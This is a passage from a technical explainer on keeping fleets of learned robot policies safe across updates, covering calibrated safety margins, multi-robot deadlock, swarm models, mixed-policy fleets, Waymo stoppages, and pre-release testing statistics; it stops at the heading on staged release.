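A large κ slows progress when the margin is too wide and makes correction difficult when it is too narrow. If κ is 1 or more, no larger margin can satisfy the rule, because each additional centimetre could increase the errors by at least a centimetre. The system then needs a margin known to be safe for some other reason.

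### What the sensitivity bound assumes

The method assumes that small changes have limited effects. A function is Lipschitz continuous if its output changes by at most a fixed multiple of any change in its input, and that multiple is its Lipschitz constant. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues require such constants for the robot's own motion and for the neighbour's reaction, then combine them over every time step of a run to obtain β.

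If a cart receives a new speed command every 0.1 s for 5 s, and all 50 commands change by 0.1 m/s, its position changes by up to 0.5 m. Suppose the neighbour's position changes by at most 1% of that 0.5 m at each step. If the neighbour's earlier deviations never grow, the formula gives β = 2.5 and an extra margin of 0.25 m. If they can grow by 5% at every step, the extra margin is about 1.05 m, and at 10% it is 5.8 m. The formula assumes that every deviation grows as fast as it can, so when deviations can grow, β increases exponentially with the length of the run.

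By the paper's own account, this bound can be far too cautious even for runs of moderate length. Engineers can instead simulate or test plans with different margins and estimate β from the largest differences they observe. This usually gives smaller margins, but the guarantee can then also fail if the tests miss the situation in which the neighbours react most strongly.

The bound L on the plan can also be hard to obtain. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues derive it for planning problems that are convex and have a single best solution. Obstacle avoidance often doesn't meet these conditions. A cart that can pass a pallet on the left or the right may switch sides when the margin grows by a centimetre, and its commands then change too abruptly for any modest value of L to cover.

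The method also needs a first plan that is already safe, since there are no earlier data. The paper suggests starting with a margin large enough for any permitted plan. For carts, this margin could come from physical limits. If a neighbour can accelerate or brake at up to 2 m/s², it may be up to 1 m from its predicted constant-speed position after 1 s, and up to 4 m after 2 s. A margin of 4 m leaves few routes in a warehouse, and the planner may find none. The guarantee covers only rounds in which the planner finds a plan.

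### How certain is the guarantee?

The simple rank formula guarantees a failure rate of at most α on average over all the sets of runs that engineers might have recorded. But a fleet uses only the set they did record, and an unlucky set may give a bound that is too small for as long as that bound stays in use. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues therefore choose a higher rank. With 1,000 runs, they use the 939th score instead of the 901st to be 95% confident that the failure rate is at most 10%. Their formula cannot provide this confidence with fewer than 150 runs.

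The 95% confidence applies to each update separately. Over 20 updates, the 5% risks of an unlucky calibration could add up to 100%. To keep the total risk at 5%, each calibration would need a confidence of 99.75%, which with 1,000 runs means using the 955th score. A team that updates often must therefore accept wider margins or collect more data.

This guarantee holds in every round, whether or not the margin settles. The paper's convergence result requires a stricter condition, κ < 1/3, and a margin that calibration would leave unchanged. With κ = 0.3, each round reduces the distance to that margin by at least 14%, apart from errors due to the limited number of runs. These errors can add up, so if q is off by up to 2 cm in each round, the margin may remain up to 20 cm from the value at which it would stop changing.

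In the car simulation, the margin shrank from its cautious starting value and settled at about 0.78 m. The pedestrian stayed within that margin in at least the required 90% of runs, and the car kept its distance just as reliably. Two methods that calibrated only once used margins of about 0.54 m, and the pedestrian almost always went outside those margins.

A second test involved one drone flying among five others with learned policies. The first margin was 8 m. The initial calibration gave about 1.31 m, but with κ = 0.6 the rule allowed only

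(1.31 + 0.6 × 8)/1.6 ≈ 3.82 m

in the next round. After five updates, the margin was 1.02 m, and the drone made much faster progress towards its goal. No run ended in a collision.

However, the simpler methods also produced no collisions. The drones had learned together to avoid one another, so their behaviour hardly changed when one of them reduced its margin. The test shows that the method can shrink a very cautious margin, but not that the additional allowance was necessary. The paper also gives no derivation for its value of κ, which was above the limit in the convergence theorem.

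### Recalibrating until nothing changes

Binny and Dixit don't calculate the effect of an update in advance. They run the vehicles with the current margin, calibrate on the new data, and repeat until the margin barely changes. To avoid large jumps, they move only part of the way to each new value:

r_new = (1 − γ) r_old + γ q.

When γ = 0.9, a calibration result of 0.8 m reduces a margin of 1.5 m to 0.87 m. The rule based on κ shrinks a margin in the same way, with γ = 1/(1 + κ). A γ of 0.9 would therefore be safe if κ were at most 0.11, but Binny and Dixit choose γ by experiment and do not claim this.

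Their theorem shows that the process converges if any change in the margin leads to a smaller change in the next calibration result. For example, if reducing the margin by 10 cm changes the next result by at most 8 cm, successive changes shrink towards zero. If the next result changes by 12 cm, the margin may swing back and forth indefinitely. The margin matches the vehicles' behaviour only once the process has converged, so the guarantee applies only then.

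The researchers tested the method in simulation with vehicles crossing a circle. With two vehicles, both avoided each other, but only one used a margin. With three vehicles, all three used one. The researchers kept the trajectory predictor fixed in one version and retrained it every round in the other.

| Vehicles | Method | Runs with a collision | Positions outside the margin | Goal reached safely |
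|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two (limit 15%) | No margin | 43.0% | – | 57.0% |
| | One calibration | 0% | 0.3% | 90.5% |
| | Repeated calibration | 0.5% | 12.4% | 96.5% |
| | Repeated, with retrained predictor | 1.5% | 4.1% | 97.0% |
| Three (limit 10%) | No margin | 35.2% | – | 24.5% |
| | One calibration | 2.3% | 40.4% | 88.5% |
| | Repeated calibration | 1.0% | 11.0% | 87.5% |
| | Repeated, with retrained predictor | 0% | 7.1% | 97.0% |

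Repeated calibration with a retrained predictor worked well in both cases by the end, but the earlier rounds were much worse. With three vehicles, 71% of positions were outside the margin in the first round, 27% in the second, and 12% in the third. Only the fourth round met the 10% limit. In the first round, 5.8% of runs included a collision. Such failures are harmless in a simulator, but real carts would have to operate with an invalid guarantee for three rounds.

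The margins may also keep changing after the fourth round. When Binny and Dixit kept running the version with a fixed predictor after its stopping rule was met, the three vehicles' margins began to change again. They conclude that the point of convergence is unstable, though stronger smoothing reduced the swings. A small change between two rounds is therefore weak evidence that the margin has settled, and a team would need to keep checking the margin in service.

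### One score per mission

The two methods discussed so far protect one robot or treat each robot separately. Cherenson and Panagou (2026), in *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems*, extend the approach to cooperating teams. Their method, MA-ICP, gives each class of robots, such as drones or ground vehicles, its own margin. The margin covers an error that matters to the controller, such as the difference between a robot's predicted and actual acceleration. A safety filter based on a control barrier function can then allow for that error.

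Errors within a team are rarely independent. If one drone drifts off course, its neighbours have to react, and all their predictions may get worse at once. The 3,000 scores from six drones flying 500 missions should therefore not be treated as independent evidence. MA-ICP combines the scores from each mission into one score per class. Robots within a mission may then influence each other in any way, as long as the missions are independent of one another and take place under the same conditions.

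The mission's score depends on how many robots are allowed to exceed the margin. If five robots track a target and one is allowed to exceed it, the mission's score is the fourth smallest of their five scores. If that score is within the margin, at least four robots are too. If no robot is allowed to exceed the margin, the mission's score is the largest of the five.

Permitting one failure weakens the guarantee for any single robot. Suppose the guarantee is that at least four of five robots stay within the margin in at least 90% of missions. For a robot picked at random, the guaranteed probability of staying within it is only 0.9 × 4/5 = 72%. This may be enough for tracking, where one good estimate can replace another, but it would be a poor basis for preventing collisions.

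The update rule is the same as before, except that a change in one class's margin can affect the other classes. For two classes, the method normally combines the two margin changes by taking the square root of the sum of their squares. If both classes have a margin of 1.5 m, a calibration result of 0.8 m and a κ of 0.3, and their margins shrink equally, each can fall only to about 1.01 m instead of 0.96 m. If no set of margins satisfies the rule for every class, the team returns to its initial margins, which must be safe throughout.

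The robots can compute this bound without a central computer. Each robot keeps its own scores and exchanges estimates of the score at the required rank with its neighbours. These estimates may still be too low after a limited number of exchanges, so the robots count how many scores lie below the proposed value and raise it if necessary. The result may be higher than the exact bound but is never lower. The communication network must stay connected while the robots compute.

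### Carrying a load, avoiding obstacles and tracking a target

The most complete test of MA-ICP simulated three light-lift and three heavy-lift drones carrying a load together. The score was the largest difference between the force a drone commanded and the force it produced during a 10 s mission. All three drones of a class had to stay within their margin in at least 90% of missions. The drones flew 500 missions in each of five rounds.

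| | Light-lift drones | Heavy-lift drones |
|---|---|---|
| κ | 0.106 | 0.324 |
| Initial margin | 1.5 N | 1.5 N |
| Final margin | 0.159 N | 1.481 N |
| Missions within the final margin | 99.93% | 96.11% |

The light-lift drones needed only about a tenth of their initial margin, while the heavy-lift drones needed almost all of theirs. A single margin for the whole team would have been far too wide for the light-lift drones or too narrow for the heavy-lift ones. With the margins, the largest height error in each mission averaged 7.7 cm, compared with 10.5 cm for a controller that used none. The typical error over a whole mission was slightly larger with the margins, at 5.6 cm instead of 5.3 cm.

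Cherenson and Panagou derived both values of κ from the equations of the simulation. They traced the effect of a change in the margins through five rounds of negotiation about how to share the load, then through the drones' motion and back into the force errors. In every pair of simulated missions they compared, the scores changed by less than the derived limit. The derivation used known controller settings, limits on every source of error, and a communication network that never changed or lost a message. Few real teams can be described this completely, especially if a neural network chooses the commands.

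In the second test, teams of three ground vehicles and three drones held a formation while moving around obstacles. The robots used learned models of how their surroundings and neighbours affected their acceleration, and the margins covered those models' errors. MA-ICP reduced the margins after each of ten rounds with 300 missions, and coverage stayed above 90%.

When the researchers set κ to zero, ignoring the effect of changing the margins, coverage fell below the target and fewer robots avoided collisions after the first update. When each robot calibrated its own margin without accounting for changes in the others' margins, the drones' coverage fell below the target after the fifth round. Both shortcuts also sometimes missed the coverage target in the third test, in which teams of ten robots tracked moving targets. MA-ICP again kept coverage above 90% while reducing the area in which the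 robots expected to find the moving target.

These two tests provide weaker evidence for the guarantee itself, because the paper gives no derivation for their values of κ, which were 9.4 and 10.3 for the formation and 1.6 and 11.6 for tracking. If the true sensitivity were higher, the theorem would not apply, even though the observed coverage was good. The rule also becomes more cautious in more complicated systems. With κ = 9.4, a single margin can close less than a tenth of the gap to q in each round, and it can never grow. Whenever the errors exceed the current margin, the team has to return to the initial one.

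### From a margin to a network's weights

All three methods allow only certain kinds of policy update, and none replaces the weights of a policy network. The theory of Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues covers a planned sequence of commands that the robot repeats without reacting to what it observes. Cherenson and Panagou allow robots to react, but they change only the margins and kept the learned models frozen in the formation test. In one version, Binny and Dixit also retrain a predictor, but not the controller that uses it.

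Engineers can compare two command sequences step by step before the robot moves. To compare two networks, they need to know how much the networks' commands can differ across all the observations the robots might receive. A calculated limit on that difference tends to become looser with every layer, as with the interval networks in the previous section.

Even a small limit on that difference wouldn't be enough, because a valid sensitivity bound has to cover the whole closed loop, including the neighbours' reactions. The earlier example, in which a 0.1 m/s change required up to 5.8 m of extra margin, didn't even include a robot that reacts to its neighbour. For a retrained network, the calculated margin could easily exceed the width of the warehouse.

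Engineers could instead estimate the sensitivity by running both networks in the same simulated situations, but the simulations may miss the encounters where the two networks differ most.

If a planner or filter outside the network applies the margin, engineers can avoid comparing the networks by treating the new policy as a new starting point and returning to a margin wide enough for any permitted behaviour. After enough runs with the new policy, they calibrate again and let the margin shrink under the usual rule. The robots will be slow at first, and the wide margin must be safe for the new policy too. During a gradual rollout, engineers also have to keep the share of updated robots constant while they collect the runs, because moving from 10% to 20% changes what each robot encounters.

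The sensitivity bound also covers only changes caused by the robots' own updates. If the warehouse becomes busier in December or a new shift of workers walks different routes, the old runs no longer represent current operation, even if every policy and margin stays the same.

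## Can every robot stay within its limits while the group fails?

Every robot in a group can obey its speed and separation limits while the group blocks an exit, clogs an aisle or stops altogether. Margins, filters and certificates keep robots apart, but they don't ensure that the robots reach their destinations. A policy update can cause such a failure without making any robot break a limit, so tests of individual robots may not reveal it.

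### How two safe robots stop each other

The simplest group failure is deadlock, in which robots halt before they reach their goals and stay halted until something intervenes. Suppose two robots face each other, each with its goal behind the other. Both policies output a command to drive straight ahead at 0.30 m/s, and both robots use the barrier filter described earlier, with a minimum separation of 0.6 m and γ = 1 per second. Five seconds after they were 1.0 m apart, the robots are within 4 mm of the minimum separation and closing at less than 4 mm/s, so they have practically stopped even though both policies still output 0.30 m/s.

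*The Before, During and After of Multi-Robot Deadlock* (Grover, Liu and Sycara, 2022) proves that deadlock always happens in such a line-up if each controller steers straight for its goal at a speed proportional to the remaining distance. Making one controller more aggressive than the other only affects which robot's filter intervenes first.

The paper describes deadlock as a balance of forces. The policy's command pulls the robot towards its goal, and each neighbour at the minimum distance acts like a spring that pushes it away. In the example, a pull of 0.30 m/s meets an equal and opposite push. If two neighbours blocked the way instead, one 30° to the left of the robot's path and one 30° to the right, each would push with about 0.17 m/s. The sideways parts of the two pushes would cancel, and the backward parts would add up to 0.30 m/s.

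This balance is possible only at the edge of the safe set, where at least one neighbour is exactly 0.6 m away and h is zero. As long as h is positive for every neighbour, the filter allows some movement towards each of them, so a robot whose policy proposes to move can at least move slowly. Grover, Liu and Sycara's earlier *Deadlock Analysis and Resolution for Multi-Robot Systems* (2019) reached the same conclusion for robots with limited acceleration. The filter is therefore working as designed when the robots get stuck, and a monitor that checks only their separation reports no violation.

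In open space, a deadlock between two robots is easily disrupted. If both policies also command a drift to the robot's own right at 3 cm/s, the filter doesn't change this sideways movement, and the robots pass each other in about three seconds. When Grover and colleagues tested two real robots, sensor noise prevented the perfect alignment needed for deadlock, so they had to start the test as if the robots were already stuck. Three real robots did get stuck, and someone had to free them by hand.

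Retraining could accidentally remove a drift like this because straight paths are shorter. Each robot would then follow its route more precisely and obey the same limits, but the group would be more likely to get stuck.

Testing every possible deadlock in advance is impractical for larger groups. Grover and colleagues distinguish arrangements by which robots are at the minimum distance from each other, and count one for two robots, four for three and 18 for four. Their lower bound for ten robots is about two million.

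### Getting the robots moving again

A small random push can end a deadlock, but the robots may fall straight back into it. Grover and colleagues propose a method with a proof instead:

1. The robots detect a deadlock when their filtered commands are almost zero and they are still far from their goals.
2. They circle around each other at exactly the minimum distance until they have swapped places.
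3. They drive to their goals, and the distance between them no longer shrinks.

The proof covers two robots, and the paper calls the extension to three trivial. The method handles three robots only when every pair is at the minimum distance. The robots must also begin to circle together and have enough room to circle, which two carts in a narrow aisle would lack.

Later methods act before the robots stop. In *Adaptive Deadlock Avoidance for Decentralized Multi-agent Systems via CBF-inspired Risk Measurement* (Zhang, Lyu and colleagues, 2025), each robot computes a risk score from how close the others are and how fast it is approaching them. As the score rises, the robot temporarily steers as if its goal lay in a different direction, so that the pull towards the goal and the push from a neighbour no longer act along the same line. In a simulation of four robots swapping places, the robots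 got stuck after about 70 time steps when they used an ordinary controller with a barrier filter. With the new method, all four reached their goals, and sooner than with an older method that made them detour from the start. The researchers also tested the new method with up to 12 simulated robots and with four real ones.

The proof assumes that the pull and the push are not perfectly aligned at the start, and each robot must know the positions and velocities of all the others. The risk score is an average over all the other robots, which could also cause problems in a large warehouse. If a cart is nose to nose with one neighbour while fifty others are far away, the average may be too low to trigger the detour. The tests would not have revealed this problem because their symmetrical layouts brought all the robots together.

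*LIVEPOINT* (Chen and Chandra, 2025) changes the robots' speeds without changing their paths. Suppose two robots are approaching the same crossing, and each is one robot length away. The first must travel two lengths to clear the crossing in the time the second travels one length to reach it, so the first has to drive twice as fast. The method makes this adjustment when the robots' relative motion points within about 17° of a direct collision.

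They tested it on two simulated drones, with 50 runs at a narrow doorway and 50 at an intersection. Both drones reached their goals in every run. Without the speed adjustment, every run ended in a collision. A controller that combined a barrier function with planning ahead collided in all 50 doorway runs and deadlocked in all 50 intersection runs.

The simulation updated the drones one after the other, which already gave them an order. Two robots that decide at the same moment might both slow down. The proof that there is a single best adjustment also excludes robots with equal speeds, which is the most symmetrical case. Larger groups would be difficult too, because the method requires one robot in every pair to be at least twice as fast as the other. If five robots met at a junction and the fastest drove at 1.6 m/s, the slowest could drive at no more than 0.1 m/s.

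### When standing still is a hazard

The safety layers described earlier often fall back on braking and treat a group at rest as safe. This is reasonable for carts in a closed warehouse, but a stationary robot can be dangerous in a public place. The robots in *Autonomous Robotic Swarms* (Abeywickrama, Lee and colleagues, 2024) fetch and store coats in a cloakroom at public events. They must keep the fire exit clear, and fewer than 10% of them may stand still for more than ten seconds outside the delivery area, so one stalled robot in a group of five breaks the second rule.

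Waiting can also use up the energy a robot needs to leave. In July 2026, idling Waymo cars ran out of charge in holiday gridlock and blocked traffic for hours, according to Trock's *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* (2026). A drone that hovers while it waits for a free path has the same problem and less time to solve it.

Engineers can add a progress limit to the envelope, such as requiring every robot outside the delivery area to move at least once every ten seconds. A monitor can easily check this, but a filter may be unable to enforce it. When two robots meet in a narrow aisle, they can't go forward without breaking the separation limit or wait longer than ten seconds without breaking the progress limit. At least one has to back out, so the backup controller needs a route to a place where stopping is harmless.

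### Counting robots instead of tracking them

Deadlock involves particular robots, but limits such as "fewer than 10% standing still" apply to the whole group. Schupp, Leofante and colleagues (2022), in *Robot Swarms as Hybrid Systems*, study emergent behaviour, meaning patterns that arise from local interactions without anyone programming them. In their example, each robot flashes a light when its internal clock reaches a set value, and every other robot then moves its clock forward. Eventually all the robots flash together, although no controller contains an instruction to synchronise.

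A model that combines separate models of every robot quickly becomes too large to analyse as robots are added. A macroscopic model is smaller because it records only how many robots are in each state. If each robot can be in one of six states, five robots have 6⁵ = 7,776 combinations of states but only 252 possible sets of counts. For 50 robots, there are about 8 × 10³⁸ combinations and 3.5 million sets of counts. However, the macroscopic model does not distinguish one robot from another.

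Abeywickrama and colleagues built such a model for the cloakroom. A robot was either searching for a carrier (a small platform that holds the coats), picking one up or dropping it off, or avoiding a collision during one of these tasks. Simulations provided the probabilities:

1. The researchers ran 1,000 trials of 200 s in a simple simulator and ten in a more detailed one.
2. They recorded the robots' positions and, in the simple simulator, how many robots were in each state.
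3. They averaged the results over the trials and sorted the probabilities into five levels.
4. They used these data to build models for the model checker PRISM and checked about 55 properties.

The approach is called corroborative because it compares the models with the two simulators and with five trials on real robots. Each trial used five robots in an area 3.7 m square. The following results are the average times the robots spent near the fire exit in a 200 s trial.

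| Situation | Detailed simulation | Real robots |
|---|---|---|
| A robot in the exit zone | 46 s | 73 s |
| More than one robot in the buffer around it | 11 s | 44 s |
| A single robot in the buffer | 31 s | 80 s |

The robots broke the rule in both the simulations and the real trials. They moved at random and avoided obstacles, but their controllers contained nothing about the exit. The exit zone covers about 11% of the floor, so a robot that wandered evenly across the floor would spend about 11% of its time there. With five such robots, at least one would be in the zone about 46% of the time, and with ten, about 70%. Adding robots therefore makes the group's record worse even if each robot behaves as before.

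The simulation was too optimistic, however. Real robots spent 1.6 times as long in the exit zone as the simulated ones, and the buffer held more than one robot for four times as long. If the rule had allowed 60 s in the exit zone, a model based on the detailed simulation would have passed a group that failed in reality. Five real trials are too few to measure the difference precisely, and the cameras sometimes lost track of a robot.

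The model also showed that robots in the simple simulation were avoiding each other more often than they were working. The researchers warn that this could lead to livelock, in which robots keep moving but make no progress. A rule against standing still would not detect livelock.

### What retraining does to the model

The cloakroom robots followed programmed rules, but engineers could build the same kind of model for learned policies. Retraining a policy would then change the model's probabilities, and engineers would have to estimate all of them again. A model with only two states, driving and waiting, can show why.

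Suppose 100 carts share a floor. Every second, a driving cart has a probability p of having to wait, and a waiting cart has a probability r of driving on. If w is the share of carts that are waiting, the numbers balance when

(1 − w) p = w r, so w = p/(p + r).

With p = 5% and r = 20%, 20 carts are waiting on average. The operator allows an average of up to 30.

A new policy makes robots look around a little longer before driving on, which lowers r to 15% and raises the average wait from 5 s to 6.7 s. If engineers update r but keep the old value of p, the model predicts 5/(5 + 15) = 25% waiting, which is within the limit.

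But waiting carts get in the way of others, so p rises as more carts wait. Suppose p is 1% on an empty floor and rises by 0.2 percentage points for every waiting cart. With 20 carts waiting, this gives the original 5%. Under the new policy, the number of waiting carts reaches equilibrium at about 34.5, where p is 7.9%. The group exceeds its limit even though every cart keeps its distance and waits only 1.7 s longer each time.

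Engineers therefore need data from a group in which all the carts run the new policy, at the density expected in service. Collecting enough data need not be difficult. If the observations were independent, 20 waiting carts would produce 1,000 seconds of total waiting time in 50 s, enough to estimate a probability of 20% to within about 2.5 percentage points. Observations of carts in the same queue aren't independent, so the recording has to be longer and cover many separate queues.

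### Crowding magnifies a small change

The same model shows why a test with a few robots can miss the effect of an update. In the table, only the number of carts changes, while the floor and the probabilities stay the same.

| Carts | Waiting under the old policy | Waiting under the new policy | Change in the number driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5% | 7% | −2% |
| 50 | 8% | 14% | −6% |
| 100 | 20% | 34% | −18% |
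| 150 | 39% | 53% | −23% |

With ten carts, the update appears to do almost no harm. With 100, it reduces the number of carts in motion by nearly a fifth, because each waiting cart delays others, which then delay more. Adding carts also helps less than before. Going from 100 to 150 carts puts 12 more in motion under the old policy but only five more under the new one.

These numbers are invented, but experiments have shown that performance can drop sharply as a group grows. In the tests of command blending by Sheikhi and colleagues, described earlier, the share of robots that reached their targets fell by more than a third when the group grew from 13 to 16. The policy stayed the same, so the tests measured only the effect of group size. To find out how an update interacts with crowding, engineers would have to run the old and new policies at several densities, including the highest expected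 in service.

### Old and new policies on the same floor

During an update, a fleet may contain both the old and new versions of a policy. Each version may work well with copies of itself but fail with the other, because training can settle on any of several equally good conventions. In multi-agent research, pairing policies from separate training runs is called cross-play, and coordination between policies that have never been paired before is called zero-shot coordination.

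Two robots that meet face to face in an aisle can block each other even if each stays within its limits. Suppose robots running the old policy drift to their right and robots running the new one drift to their left. Two robots with the same policy pass each other easily. But when an old robot meets a new one, both drift towards the same side of the aisle, because one's right is the other's left, and they stay face to face. In the open, small errors would eventually let them slip past each other, but between shelves they may run out of room first.

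If robots meet at random, the share of mixed encounters depends on how many robots have the new policy.

| Robots with the new policy | Pairs with both policies | Groups of five with both policies |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 10% | 18% | 41% |
| 50% | 50% | 94% |
| 90% | 18% | 41% |
| 100% | 0% | 0% |

Tests before and after the update would miss the conflict, because it exists only while the fleet is running both policy versions. It is also more common where many robots meet. When half the fleet has the new policy, a junction with five robots almost always contains both versions.

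The deadlock papers provide only indirect evidence about mixed fleets, since none of them pairs an old version of a learned policy with a new one. The proof by Grover and colleagues shows that robots still get stuck when their controllers differ in how aggressively they approach their goals, so a difference between two policies is not enough to break the symmetry. In one of the comparisons by Chen and Chandra, a drone with a barrier filter collided in all 100 runs with a second drone that followed a fixed path and didn't react. This is weak evidence that an uncooperative partner is dangerous, because two drones that both used such a filter without the speed adjustment also collided every time. Two drones with the same neural path planner collided in every run too, so sharing a learned policy didn't guarantee success.

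The methods for ending a deadlock also depend on shared conventions. Robots that circle each other must turn in the same direction, and robots that adjust their speeds must agree on which goes first. A traffic rule for the whole fleet, like the one described earlier, could settle both choices.

### A fleet stopped by a blackout

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to about a third of San Francisco and switched off many traffic lights. Waymo's driverless taxis stopped at intersections with their hazard lights on, and the company suspended service until the next day, according to Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026). Waymo had more than 800 cars in the Bay Area, and videos showed several stuck at the same junctions, according to Jacobs's *Waymo's robotaxis froze when San Francisco's traffic lights went dark*.

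In a statement quoted by Cyprus Mail, Waymo said that its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes request confirmation from a human at the company. On the day of the blackout, they crossed more than 7,000 dark intersections, but the outage caused "a concentrated spike" in requests, and the delayed answers added to the congestion. Requesting confirmation is a sensible precaution for a single car, but hundreds of cars were relying on the same people at the same time.

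Waymo said the confirmation procedure dated from its early deployment, so a rule introduced for a smaller fleet had stayed in place as the fleet grew. This explanation doesn't involve a software update. Jacobs mentions a software recall earlier that month, but that was for a separate problem with stopped school buses.

An update could still have a similar effect. Suppose the staff can answer 40 requests a minute, and a new policy makes cars ask 10% more often. On an ordinary evening, requests rise from 20 to 22 a minute, and nobody notices. During a blackout, they rise from 38 to almost 42, and the queue grows by nearly two cars a minute. After an hour, more than 100 cars are waiting. Each may be blocking other cars, which then also need help.

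Waymo paused its San Francisco service again in November 2026 after several cars failed to get through flooded streets and caused traffic jams, according to Campbell's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026). The company had tightened its weather restrictions across the fleet after the flood incident in April. It is unclear whether those restrictions contributed to the November stoppage, but an update that makes every car more cautious near water can protect each car and still leave more of them stranded at once.

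## What must be checked again before and during a fleet update?

Hundreds of cautious robotaxis can block a city's junctions, which a test of one would not reveal. Engineers therefore have to test an update on the robots as a group and keep testing after the first ones have received it.

Suppose an operator has teams of five robots that count stock in many separate warehouses. Together the teams complete 10,000 missions a day, and the operator wants to replace their policy. A cautious release could follow these steps:

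1. List the assumptions that the new policy could break.
2. Replay the situations in which earlier policies failed.
3. Test the new policy together with its monitor, filter and backup controller.
4. Run it in simulation, then in shadow mode, where it computes commands that the robots don't carry out.
5. Release it to a few teams, then to more.
6. Return to the old policy if the robots exceed a limit set in advance.

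### Finding the assumptions an update touches

Retraining can change behaviour that nobody meant to change, so a list of intended changes is a poor guide to what needs checking. A safer method is to run the old and new policies in simulation from the same starting positions and compare the quantities that the safety evidence depends on, such as top speed, braking rate, computing time and time spent in narrow aisles. If the top speed of the two robots from the first section rises from 2 m/s to 2.3 m/s, they need 3.7 m to stop instead of 3.0 m. Engineers then have to change the monitor's threshold and the filter's settings before the fleet switches to the new policy.

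The comparison covers only the simulated runs, so a policy that reached at most 2.3 m/s in a thousand of them may reach 2.6 m/s in the next unless the safety layer limits its speed. A monitor that reads the network's activations must be tested again after the update and probably refitted. A property proved for a certified parameter region still holds if the new weights lie inside that region.

### Replaying old failures

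A counterexample is a run that violates a safety property. Engineers can save each one and replay it with every later policy. This takes little compute and focuses testing on situations known to be difficult.

Gangopadhyay, Dasgupta and Dey (2023), in *Counterexample-Guided Policy Refinement in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, searched simulated teams for runs that violated safety requirements and retrained the policies on them. They used the results of earlier runs to choose starting conditions likely to cause a violation. The first repair looked for a safe way to the goal. If it found none, the second taught the robots to stay somewhere safe. The table shows how many of the saved runs still failed.

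| Team | Violation | Before | After first repair | After second repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two walking robots carrying a package | A robot tilts too far | 133 | 6 | 0 |
| | The robots collide | 12 | 1 | 0 |
| | The package falls | 11 | 1 | 0 |
| Three cars in a platoon | A car leaves its path | 25 | 0 | – |
| | Cars collide | 50 | 5 | 0 |
| | The platoon stops without need | 21 | 0 | – |

A repair can also cause a new failure. In one of the paper's examples, two robots cross a grid, and a correction that steers one away from a fire sends it into the cell the other is entering. The robots in these tests shared one network, so correcting one robot's behaviour could change every robot's. Gangopadhyay and colleagues therefore penalised every kind of violation during the repair, not just the one they were correcting.

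The repaired policies were trained on the same runs that produced the zeros in the table, so those zeros don't measure how safe the policies are. A fresh search of 200 runs found no violations by the walking robots, which is better evidence. But the search deliberately picks difficult cases, so its results can't be converted into a failure rate. Policies trained from scratch with penalties corrected the smallest share of the known failures in all three test environments, so a full retraining can leave old failures in place or bring them back.

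A counterexample saved for replay should contain the starting positions, the disturbances and the policy version of each neighbour. It should not fix the commands, because the new policy has to choose its own. The robots may then take another route and never reach the difficult encounter, so engineers should also vary the starting positions. Some counterexamples should stay out of the training data, because otherwise the replay tests only whether the policy has learned those particular cases.

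### Testing the whole package

Engineers should simulate the policy, monitor, filter and backup controller together, because they tuned each of them to the others. Running the simulation with the filter enabled tests whether the group stays inside its envelope, and running it with the filter disabled shows how often the policy alone would leave the envelope. Engineers should also cause faults deliberately, for example by cutting off a robot's radio just when the backup controller has to take over.

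*Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment* (Curcio, Cao and Caccamo, 2026) made this kind of testing part of training, though only for single robots. Its method tests a policy on random simulated scenarios. If the policy fails, the method adds the failed scenarios to the training set, resumes training, and later restarts the test from zero. A policy passes after 459 runs without a failure, which gives 99% confidence that it fails in at most 1% of scenarios. Four policies trained with more common methods earned similar rewards in training but violated a limit in 5% to 48% of simulated drone flights.

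The count of clean runs should restart from zero for each new policy, because the earlier runs tested a different one. But repeating the test increases the risk that a policy passes by luck. A policy that fails in just over 1% of scenarios has almost a 1% chance of passing. If a team tests 20 such policies, the chance that at least one passes is about 18%. A team that retrains until it gets a pass should therefore require more clean runs at each attempt.

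A pass also applies only to the simulator used for the test. Curcio and colleagues tried two drone policies that had passed for a small range of starting states in a more detailed simulator, and neither finished its course. The course may have taken the drones outside the tested range. Policies that had passed for a much larger range finished the course and then flew a real drone, even in the wind of a large fan. The gap between simulation and reality may be wider for groups of robots. In the cloakroom trials described earlier, real robots spent 1.6 times as long in the fire exit zone as simulated ones.

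### What shadow mode misses

In shadow mode, the new policy receives live observations from the real robots while the old policy still drives them. Engineers check how often the policies disagree, whether the filter would have accepted the new commands, and how long the new network takes to compute them. Shadow mode is a useful addition to simulation because it includes real sensor noise and traffic.

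But shadow mode can't show where the new commands would have led, because the old policy is still driving and neighbouring robots react only to what it does. For example, the new policy might start to brake 0.1 s too late when two robots approach each other at 2 m/s each. The log may show a disagreement in only one time step, because the old policy then slows the robots and the two policies agree again. If the new policy had been driving, the robots' centres would have ended up 0.2 m apart instead of 0.6 m. The new policy can therefore agree with the old one in 99.9% of the log and still cause a collision when deployed.

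### What a clean record proves

Only the new policy's own missions show how the group behaves under it. If its true failure rate is p, the probability of completing n independent missions without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. With p = 0.1% and n = 3,000, this is

0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 5%.

If the failure rate were 0.1%, the chance of completing 3,000 missions without a failure would be about 5%, and a higher rate would make it even smaller. After 3,000 clean missions, engineers can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most about 0.1%. For n clean missions, this bound is roughly 3/n.

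| Clean missions | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures still possible at 10,000 missions a day |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 100 a day |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 a day |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 a day |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 1 every ten days |

The true rate may be much lower than the bound, but the record can't show that. If the old policy failed once in 10,000 missions, showing that the new one is no worse takes about 30,000 missions without a failure. The whole fleet would need three days to complete them and would run an unproven policy during that time.

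The formula applies to missions rather than individual robot runs because failures on one mission, like the prediction errors discussed earlier, tend to occur together, for example when all the robots share a slippery floor. Suppose the operator counts 3,000 robot runs from 600 missions with five robots each. In the extreme case where all five robots on a mission always succeed or fail together, the runs contain only 600 independent results, and the bound is 0.5% instead of 0.1%.

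Even missions can depend on each other. Where hundreds of carts share a floor, one jam can delay dozens of jobs, so a whole shift may have to count as a single result. The missions must also resemble future ones, for example in aisle width.

### Releasing the policy in stages

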